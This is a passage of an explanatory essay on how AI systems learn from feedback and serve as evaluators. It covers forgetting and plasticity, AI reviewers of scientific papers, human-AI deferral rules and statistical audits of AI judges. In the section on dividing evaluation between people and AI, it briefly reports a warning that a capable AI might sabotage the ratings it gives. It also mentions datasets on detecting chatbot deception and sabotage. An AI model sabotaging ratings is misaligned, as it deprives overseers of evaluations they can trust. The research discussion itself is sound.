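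To credit reinforcement learning with a solution, researchers would need to test the model as it was before that training, with the same tools, checker and number of attempts. They would also need to count the failures, since ten solved problems could come from 20 attempted or 20,000. A problem may stay open because nobody had time for it, and a model might then solve it with a standard technique. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model has lost the overconfidence in existing methods that Sawhney and Sellke observed.

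### Why good feedback may change little

A learner's estimates can barely change in response to valid new outcomes because old data outnumber them. Suppose a hospital's model has 9,000 records from when an antibiotic cured 70% of patients. Resistance has since spread, and the drug now cures 40%, while an alternative cures 60%. After 1,000 new patients, the cure rate in the pooled records is still 67%, so the model keeps recommending the old drug. It switches only after 4,500 new patients have received the worse treatment.

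The hospital could give recent records more weight or discard the old ones, but the old records may contain the only information about rare side effects. Neural networks have a similar problem. They use many of the same parameters for different tasks, so training on something new can damage what they learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Developers reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training or by penalising large changes, and both also hold the model back. Suppose new evidence supports a prediction of 40% and the old prediction was 70%. If training minimises

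(θ − 40)² + λ(θ − 70)²

the result is θ = (40 + 70λ)/(1 + λ). With no protection, λ = 0, the prediction moves all the way to 40%. With λ = 1 it stops at 55%, and with λ = 3 it stops at 62.5%, high enough for the hospital to keep using the old drug. The conflict is less severe when the new lesson concerns different cases, because a large network may have room to learn both.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training a model to imitate new examples. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two methods at equal performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured on the new task. Staying close to the base model therefore protects old skills, although it can also limit discovery.

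A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training image-recognition networks on long sequences of tasks, such as distinguishing one pair of object types, then another. The networks eventually learned new tasks no better than very simple models do. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Bad feedback did not cause the decline, because each task came with correct labels.

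Over time, many units in these networks stopped responding to their inputs, and the networks' weights grew large. Dohare and colleagues preserved the networks' ability to learn by continually resetting a small number of rarely used units to random values. The resets add variety to the network, somewhat as exploration adds variety to a learner's data.

These networks were much smaller than modern language models and went through thousands of tasks, so the result does not show that a chatbot becomes rigid after a few updates. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They compared two versions of a model with about a billion parameters, one trained on 2.3 trillion pieces of text and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the version trained on more text did over 2% worse on several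 standard tests. Their explanation is that changing the longer-trained model's parameters did more damage to what it already knew.

### Learning from people while they work

Most developers train a model, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Some update their models with fresh outcomes from live use. One documented case is the GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

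Another example comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes releasing a version to users, recording which suggestions they accept, training on that record and releasing the next version. At the time, each round took about two hours, and the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

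Cursor gives an example of how the reward can work. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This feedback is fast and plentiful, and it comes from the people the model is meant to help. But programmers decide within seconds whether to accept a suggestion, and they may find a fault in the code a week later. They may also accept familiar code more readily than better code they would have to study, in which case more training would strengthen the model's bias toward familiar code. The labels are also selective, because the company never learns how programmers would have reacted to suggestions the model withheld.

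## How learned evaluators judge unfamiliar work

A programmer can accept or reject a suggested line of code within seconds, but the value of a scientific paper may take years to become clear, and many proposed experiments are never run. Journals and funders therefore rely on expert judgment, and some now use language models for part of it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI used an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

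An AI evaluator learns from human text and ratings, so it might learn past reviewers' preference for familiar work. But a good new paper can get a poor score for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

| Failing | What the evaluator does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising novelty | Scores new work below familiar work of equal quality | Compare new and familiar work of equal quality |
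| Failing to detect novelty | Cannot distinguish new work from old | Compare its verdicts with a careful search of earlier work |
| Rating everything alike | Gives nearly everything a similar score | Measure the spread of its scores |
| Preferring its own style | Favours writing that resembles its own | Rewrite the same content in different styles |

The common claim that AI judges reject new ideas refers only to penalising novelty, which has the least direct evidence of the four.

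### Ratings that bunch together

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the background and central puzzle of recent scientific papers, without the papers' hypotheses, and had the models propose their own. Each paper's author then rated a selection of these proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt each one. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

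The researchers gave the same instructions to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The AI ratings clustered slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

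The low correlation is a separate problem from the clustering. A judge that scored every idea between 6.0 and 6.4 could still correlate perfectly with the scientists if its small differences matched theirs, but these judges also ordered the ideas poorly.

Bao and colleagues then tested whether the judges could identify which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. They compared the judges' separate ratings of the two ideas and asked the judges directly which idea was better.

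| Judge | Correct on novelty, from separate ratings | Correct on novelty, from direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores in the first column are lower, probably because a judge that gives both ideas the same rating picks no winner. If a judge gave equal ratings to 40% of pairs and was right about 55% of the others, it would score 33%. Direct comparison avoids most ties, but the judges' answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

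These results are good evidence that the judges rated ideas too much alike and recognised novelty poorly, at least by the scientists' standards. They are not evidence that the judges penalised novelty, since a judge has to recognise novelty before it can penalise it. The three judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Recognising what is new

An evaluator needs information about existing work to recognise what is new. A language model that relies on memory may miss recent papers or cite papers that don't exist. *OpenNovelty*, a system by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), instead searches for earlier work and compares each claimed contribution with the full text of related papers. In one example, it narrowed 2,328 search results to 73 papers. The team ran it on more than 500 conference submissions, and their preliminary analysis suggests it can find closely related work that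 authors overlooked.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar system, based on GPT-4.1, with human reviewers on 182 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time.

The system's verdict was more positive than the human one in 16.3% of cases and more negative in 3.0%. DeepReviewer, another AI reviewer, was also too positive more often than too negative (21.7% against 9.1%). OpenReviewer was more often too negative (15.3% against 6.3%), as was Scideator, a tool for generating research ideas. Two of the four systems therefore leaned positive, which is evidence that AI evaluators don't generally reject new ideas.

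The 75.3% agreement is probably inflated. Afzal and colleagues designed the system's instructions using the same 182 papers they tested it on. GPT-4.1 condensed the human reviews, wrote the system's assessments and judged whether the two matched, so shared phrasing may also have raised the agreement.

### A preference for machine-written papers

The clearest evidence that learned evaluators prefer their own style comes from *LLM-REVal*, in which Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all the papers and scored them from 1 to 10, and those with an average of at least 6 counted as accepted.

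| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score in a pair on the same topic | 26% | 66% |

The AI-written papers should arguably have done worse, because their results were made up. To save time, the researchers had the model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 were the reviewers.

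Human judges who compared 15 of the pairs often disagreed with the AI reviewer. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. But these pairs had the largest differences in AI scores, where one would expect the AI reviewer's worst mistakes, so the figures don't show how often it was wrong overall.

A better way to test the effect of style is to change the wording but keep the content. When an AI model polished 40% of the text in the human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that gain may reflect clearer writing, which a human reviewer might also reward, but the 0.25-point increase is nearly as large as the original gap between human-written and AI-written papers.

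The AI reviewer also gave low scores to some papers about problems such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. The researchers revised rejected papers using the AI's comments and resubmitted them. All the AI-written papers passed within two revisions, but 5% of the human-written ones still failed after five. ICLR's reviewers had given these papers only about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted just one of them, so Li and colleagues are being generous when they argue that human experts valued them.

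Among human-written papers, those with more negative words in their abstracts tended to get lower AI scores. Among AI-written papers, they tended to get higher scores. The lower scores for human-written papers may therefore reflect a critical tone more than the topics themselves. A paper's tone also doesn't determine whether its ideas are new, so this is not a test of novelty either.

### Reviewers who raise the same points

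Kim and colleagues studied individual criticisms instead of overall scores. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours evaluating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from AI agents that could read the paper, its supplementary files and its code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

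| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more factual mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important. On the combined measure in the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged almost nine. They consider this limit a disadvantage for the AI, but it may have helped by leaving less room for minor points. The scientists agreed with each other least about significance, the measure on which the AI reviewers did best.

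The three AI reviewers repeated each other much more than people did. If one criticism is picked from each of two reviews of the same paper, the two criticisms make the same point 21% of the time for a pair of AI reviewers and about 3% of the time for a pair of people. These rates exaggerate the gap because the AI reviews are shorter, but AI reviewers still shared a much larger part of their criticisms. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, so a 21% match rate gives about three matches, enough to cover most of each review. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, so a 3% match rate gives two or three matches, enough to cover about a quarter of each review.

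High overlap between AI reviewers' criticisms means that a second or third AI reviewer adds little, and that all three may miss the same fault. However, about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. One scientist, who rarely had time to check a paper's code, was impressed that an AI reviewer had done so.

According to the scientists' comments, the AI reviewers' most common weakness was ignorance of a field's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such information internally. Here the AI reviewer did almost the opposite of copying the field's past practice. The expert may be right that the request was unreasonable,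 but the fact that withholding these details is customary does not show that it is good for science.

### How expert panels treat new proposals

Human judgment should be examined in the same way as AI judgment. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers about 15 of the 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

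Boudreau and colleagues found that scores rose slightly as proposals went from conventional to mildly novel, but that highly novel proposals scored lower. This is more direct evidence of a penalty on novelty than any of the AI studies provide. It is not conclusive, because the researchers could not randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. They used statistical controls, but they accept that highly novel projects may have worse prospects on average.

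Even if novel projects fail more often than familiar ones, giving them low scores may still be a mistake. Suppose familiar projects succeed 30% of the time and novel ones 10%, but a familiar success is worth 1 and a novel success is worth 5. The expected value is then 0.3 for a familiar project and 0.5 for a novel one. A panel that scores projects by their chance of success would rank the novel project lower, although funding it would produce more value on average.

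Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise lower, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, perhaps because experts notice more flaws in work they know well. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even after accounting for how they had rated the ideas' quality. The scientists also cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was novel. The two familiarity effects are compatible, since a researcher can be a tough critic of work in her field and still favour ideas like her own.

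Discussion can make a panel more cautious. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments in which 369 evaluators assessed 97 projects. The researchers controlled whether each evaluator saw higher or lower scores than their own from others. According to an account of such research on Roberto's blog, negative information influences reviewers' decisions more than positive information of similar size. An enthusiastic reviewer may therefore give way to a sceptical one more often than the reverse.

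Averaging scores can disadvantage new ideas even if no evaluator dislikes novelty. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A familiar proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 7 averages 7, so it ranks above a novel one with scores of 10, 7 and 3, which averages 6.7.

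### Why agreement with people proves little

Researchers often judge an AI reviewer by how well it matches human decisions, but human decisions on the same paper vary a great deal. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues note that one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The disagreement sounds much less serious in Afzal and colleagues' description of the same experiment, which says the committees disagreed on 23% of all papers.

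These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would therefore have agreed with either committee about 77% of the time, as often as the committees agreed with each other.

An AI that valued novel work correctly would also agree less often with panels that undervalue it, just as a better lending policy agreed less often with the loan officers. Bao and colleagues trained a model on their scientists' ratings, and its biology version predicted which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The model learned something about scientists' taste, but the test does not show whether the ideas scientists favor later succeed.

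A benchmark based on human reviews can also fail to credit useful criticism. Kim and colleagues' benchmark measures, among other things, how many of the human reviewers' good points an AI review includes, so a correct criticism that every human reviewer missed adds nothing to this part of the score. GPT-5.4's reviews included only 27% of the human reviewers' good points, but 94% of its criticisms met the benchmark's standard for being correct, significant and well supported.

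### Checking evaluators against later results

Replication, or repeating an earlier experiment, is a more independent check. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13. All 21 had passed peer review, so the reviewers' approval did not distinguish the findings that replicated from the eight that did not.

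Researchers can judge work better when asked to predict its result. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues let psychologists bet on replications before the results were known. Market prices predicted the right result in 71% of 41 cases, compared with 58% for a survey. However, a successful replication shows only that a finding is reliable, not that it is important, and an important idea can fail its first test.

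In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues tested whether language models and human experts could tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. Each model's choice was the version whose text was more predictable to it. This method worked well because most results fit patterns in earlier research, but it could fail on a surprising result. To check for status-quo bias, researchers would need to score the surprising results separately.

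Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used outcomes for training as well as testing in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Their system predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. After training on past results, it was right 77% of the time on ideas published after the underlying model's training data ended, while OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than guessing. On language-processing ideas, the system scored 64% and human experts 49%. The system also scored 64% on unpublished ideas, which were a harder test because the model could not have read about the results.

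Benchmark scores are a proxy for scientific value, and most fields have no measure as quick. Funding records also have selective labels, meaning that funders see results mainly for the projects they support. If their reviewers reject most highly novel proposals, an AI evaluator trained on those results will have the least data about such work.

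## Dividing evaluation between people and AI

People and AI evaluators both misjudge work, but they often notice different faults, as they did in the reviews of papers from *Nature*. An organisation that uses both could catch more errors than it would with either alone, if it can tell whose judgment to trust in each case. Evaluation also involves several jobs, so the organisation has to decide who does each one.

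### Five jobs

| Job | Case for a person | Case for an AI | Why neither is enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim and its measure | People live with the results, and their values change | An AI can search records for ways a measure could mislead | People often settle for convenient measures, and an AI learns from those choices |
| Judging cases in bulk | A person may notice a problem that no rule covers | An AI is cheap, fast and consistent | People are too slow, and an AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times |
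| Handling uncertain cases | A person can ask an applicant for missing facts | An AI can gather evidence quickly | The AI's confidence may not show which cases are uncertain |
| Auditing at random | A person's errors overlap less with the AI's | An AI can draw the sample and fetch the records | People and AI may both have learned the same past mistakes |
| Collecting outcomes | A person can authorise a trial loan and answer for it | An AI can track thousands of cases for years | No judgment can replace a result that nobody has observed |

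The case for relying on people is strongest in choosing what an algorithm should aim for. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, expect human oversight to remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate overall, partly because people are right by definition about what people want. That reason doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, which an AI may answer better. They also warn that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the ratings it gives.

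### How much a perfect combination could gain

Complementarity is the gain available when people and AI make different errors and someone combines their judgments. It depends on two shares: the cases where only the person is right, and the cases where only the AI is right. A perfect chooser, who always picks a correct answer if either side has one, would reach

accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where only the person is right

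The chooser's advantage over the better of the two equals the smaller of the two shares. If either share is zero, combining the judgments gains nothing.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both shares on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The 416 paid raters made 35,613 judgments, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a chatbot was being deceptive or whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each item without help, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that committee's answer.

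Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items. A Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser would therefore score 78.0%, almost 13 points more than the AI alone. The results for a Gemini model were similar. Only the committee was right on 13.2% of items, only the AI was right on 14.2%, and a perfect chooser would score 76.6%. We can infer little about everyday tasks from these accuracies, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which an AI model had scored below 70% in an initial screening.

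People and AI were both wrong on 22% of items, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would fail on those items. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 13%, so they share many mistakes. An error that an AI learned from human practice is especially likely to be shared, and agreement between the two then gives false reassurance.

Pairing an AI with a second AI is less useful than pairing it with a human committee. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model's errors and the committees'. On the items that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, always choosing the better answer from the two models would score 74.9%, while doing the same with one model and a committee would score 78% to 79%.

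### Choosing whom to believe

Nobody has a perfect chooser, so developers use a deferral rule, which decides case by case whether to use the AI's answer or pass the case to a person. The combined accuracy is

AI's accuracy + share of cases where the switch corrects an error − share where it creates one

A rule that switched from the AI's answer to the committee's on a random half of the items in the study would correct 6.35% and spoil 7.75%, giving an accuracy of 63.9%. To beat the AI alone, a rule has to be selective. If it switched on half of the cases where only the committee was right, it could switch on at most 41% of the cases where only the AI was right.

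Most deferral rules rely on confidence. A simple one accepts the AI's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses the person's. For this to work, the AI's confidence has to be lower when it is wrong, and calibration does not guarantee this. An AI that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers to reject.

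A ranking score, like the one in the cardiac-arrest study, measures how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the committee's members scored 0.64.

These signals were too weak to produce a reliable gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they reported whichever rule did best on the test items, which biases the results in the rules' favor. The results still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of people or AI alone. This comparison is demanding because a developer may not know in advance which will do better on a task, but it shows how little of the possible 13-point gain the rules achieved.

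Another rule used the content of the question to decide whether a person or an AI was likely to do better. It found more of the useful human corrections than a rule based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

### Why one earlier study found a gain

Two earlier studies used similar methods, and their different results help show when deferral works. Jain and colleagues tested it on fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception.

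| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Combined by a deferral rule | 89.3% | 69.3% | 0.3 points below the better source, on average |

The fact-checking AI had an informative measure of confidence. Jain and colleagues trained it to search for evidence, ran it 50 times on each sentence, and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. They passed a sentence to people if this share was 62% or less, as it was for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. This improvement of about 11 points on 15% of the sentences accounts for the whole 1.6-point gain in overall accuracy.

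The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. But a later round of human ratings, with the threshold unchanged, reached 90.3%.

The conditions in Xu and colleagues' study were much less favourable. People trailed GPT-5-mini by 19 points, and they were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. These figures imply that only the AI was right on about 28%, so switching to the human answer would hurt about three times as often as it would help. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The deferral rules therefore kept the AI's answer at least 93% of the time and gained at most 0.4 points. The study was far too small to show that a gain of that size was real.

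Shi and colleagues had more useful human answers available, but they couldn't identify them with their rules. They fitted each rule to several kinds of task at once and then applied it to all of them, including two datasets they hadn't used for fitting. A confidence threshold that suits fact-checking may be wrong for detecting lies. The fact-checking study had one task, one specialised AI and more ratings per item (an average of 5.5, compared with three).

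The errors followed patterns that a better rule for dividing the work might use. In one set of conversations, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. In another, people spotted signs that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

### When AI help weakens human judgment

An organisation can show people the AI's work and let them decide, instead of choosing between separate answers from people and the AI. This may make people more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

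In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On items where Sonnet's own benchmark answer was wrong, committees with this assistance were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without it. The share of all items where only the committee was right therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the best possible score from choosing between Sonnet's answer and the committee's on each item fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

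The other kind of assistance split a question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers Gemini was confident in. Overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the decline. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. The AI assistants also lacked web search on two datasets where the benchmark models had it, which may explain some of their bad advice. Still, when the AI's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

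Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance on questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

How much an AI assistant helps human raters depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their fact-checking assistant against no assistance, using separate groups of raters. The best version showed only search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised human accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, a difference too small to be meaningful. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but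 made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

Combined accuracy reached 91.3% when the people who handled low-confidence sentences received evidence-only help. By a later round, unassisted raters had become more skilled, and their individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped these raters, and the AI's full output made them less accurate. An organisation that gives its raters AI help would therefore need to keep testing whether the help still improves their accuracy.

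Experts with their own information may be harder to sway with an algorithm's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two equally accurate models and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each applicant. Over 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and had not been told to follow the score.

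Independence does not guarantee good decisions, and the experiment did not test whether the officers' decisions were good. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that human discretion can help or harm. In one American county, an algorithm alone would have produced a 20% racial gap in child-welfare investigations, but staff using their own judgment reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

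### Correcting many AI verdicts with a small audit

Sometimes an organisation needs to know how often an AI's outputs are good enough, rather than which ones are. It can then carefully check a small random sample and use the results to correct the estimate from the AI's verdicts on a much larger set.

Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of 10,000 items. Auditors draw another 500 at random from the same source and check them carefully. The AI passes 72% of these 500, but the auditors pass only 64%. The AI's pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 items is 62%.

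This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it gives valid margins of error without any assumptions about how the AI works. The estimate is

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ − Y)

Here p̂ is the AI's pass rate on the unaudited items and m is the number of audited ones. For each audited item, Ŷ is 1 if the AI passed it and Y is 1 if the careful check did. The sum adds up the differences between Y and Ŷ.

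For verdicts of pass or fail, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that we can write as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [a + b − (a − b)²]/m

where n is the number of unaudited items, p is the AI's true pass rate, a is the share of items it wrongly passes and b is the share it wrongly fails. The first term is the chance error in the AI's pass rate. The second is the chance error in the correction.

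Suppose the AI wrongly passed 60 of the 500 audited items and wrongly failed 20, so a = 0.12 and b = 0.04. The variance is 0.000021 + 0.000307, and the margin of error (1.96 times its square root) is about 3.6 points.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts alone | 70% | 0.9 points |
| Audit alone | 64% | 4.2 points |
| Audit and AI verdicts combined | 62% | 3.6 points |

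The estimate from the AI's verdicts alone looks the most precise, but its small margin of error does not account for the AI's bias. Adding the 10,000 AI verdicts to the audit narrows the margin about as much as another 200 careful checks would. With a better AI judge that wrongly passed 2% of items and wrongly failed 1%, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 2,800 careful checks.

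Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. A million AI verdicts would reduce the margin only from 3.6 points to 3.4, while about 1,850 audited items would reduce it to 2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the size of such audits and warns that researchers who treat AI predictions as careful labels will collect too few real labels.

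A poor judge can make the combined estimate worse than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the AI's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = audit's pass rate + λ × (AI's pass rate on unaudited items − AI's pass rate on audited items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 62.7% and a margin of 3.3 points.

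An older correction uses the AI's two error rates, as does the correction for faulty checkers of mathematical answers. The AI passed a third of the audited items that should have failed, and failed 6.25% of those that should have passed. Subtracting 0.333 from the AI's pass rate of 0.70 and dividing by 1 − 0.333 − 0.0625 gives a corrected pass rate of 60.7%. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples.

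Very small audits are unreliable with any of these methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software tool that reports no corrected results from fewer than 15 carefully checked items. Even with 15 items, the margin of error in this example would be about 20 points.

### Why auditors need a random sample and no hints

The correction works only if the audited items are typical of the rest. Suppose the company checks only items whose authors appeal against a failing verdict. In the example, the AI failed 140 of the 500 audited items, and 20 of those deserved to pass. If the appeals resemble the other failures, the careful check will pass about 14% of them, while the AI passed none. The formula then adds 14 points to the AI's pass rate, giving an estimate of 84% when the true rate is probably near 62%. Checking more appeals would narrow the estimate's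 margin of error without removing this bias.

Many organisations choose cases for human review selectively. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) shows that the usual assumptions fail under selective review, and develops a different way to detect an AI judge's bias. An auditor can check some kinds of item more often than others, but every item must have a known chance of selection so that weighting can correct for the difference.

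Auditors also need to work without seeing the AI's verdict. Suppose they see it and accept half of the AI's mistakes. They will record 6% of items as wrongly passed instead of 12%, and 2% as wrongly failed instead of 4%. The correction shrinks from 8 points to 4, and the estimate rises to 66%. The margin of error also shrinks, from 3.6 points to 2.6, because the AI appears to make fewer mistakes.

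Experiments suggest that an AI's suggestions can strongly influence human evaluators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw an AI's suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the AI's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the AI, its score on some categories was as much as 0.56 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

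Experts are also susceptible to an AI's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators marking topics in transcripts agreed with an AI 43.9% of the time when working alone and 71.5% of the time after seeing its suggestions. Some of the increase may come from the AI correctly suggesting topics the experts would have missed. But their agreement after seeing the suggestions was not independent evidence that the AI was right.

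### Supervisors who never find out

Many organisations have no random audit and rely on a supervisor who can overrule the AI. She can gradually learn how far to trust it only if she sees whether it was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how this learning can fail.

Suppose a machine advises a doctor on whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the advice was correct only if she performs the biopsy. If she doesn't, her trust in the machine stays the same. The model's term for this is verification bias, and it is the selective-labels problem applied to a supervisor's opinion of a machine.

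De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if few patients need a biopsy, the doctor may never settle on whether to trust the machine, even if it is better than she is. While she trusts it, she performs only the biopsies it recommends. Many of these are unnecessary, as they would be with any good test for a rare disease, and she never finds out that it was right to advise against the others. Her trust falls, and she starts to follow her own judgment. She then performs some biopsies that the machine advised against, sees that it was often right, and begins to trust it again, and this cycle can repeat forever.

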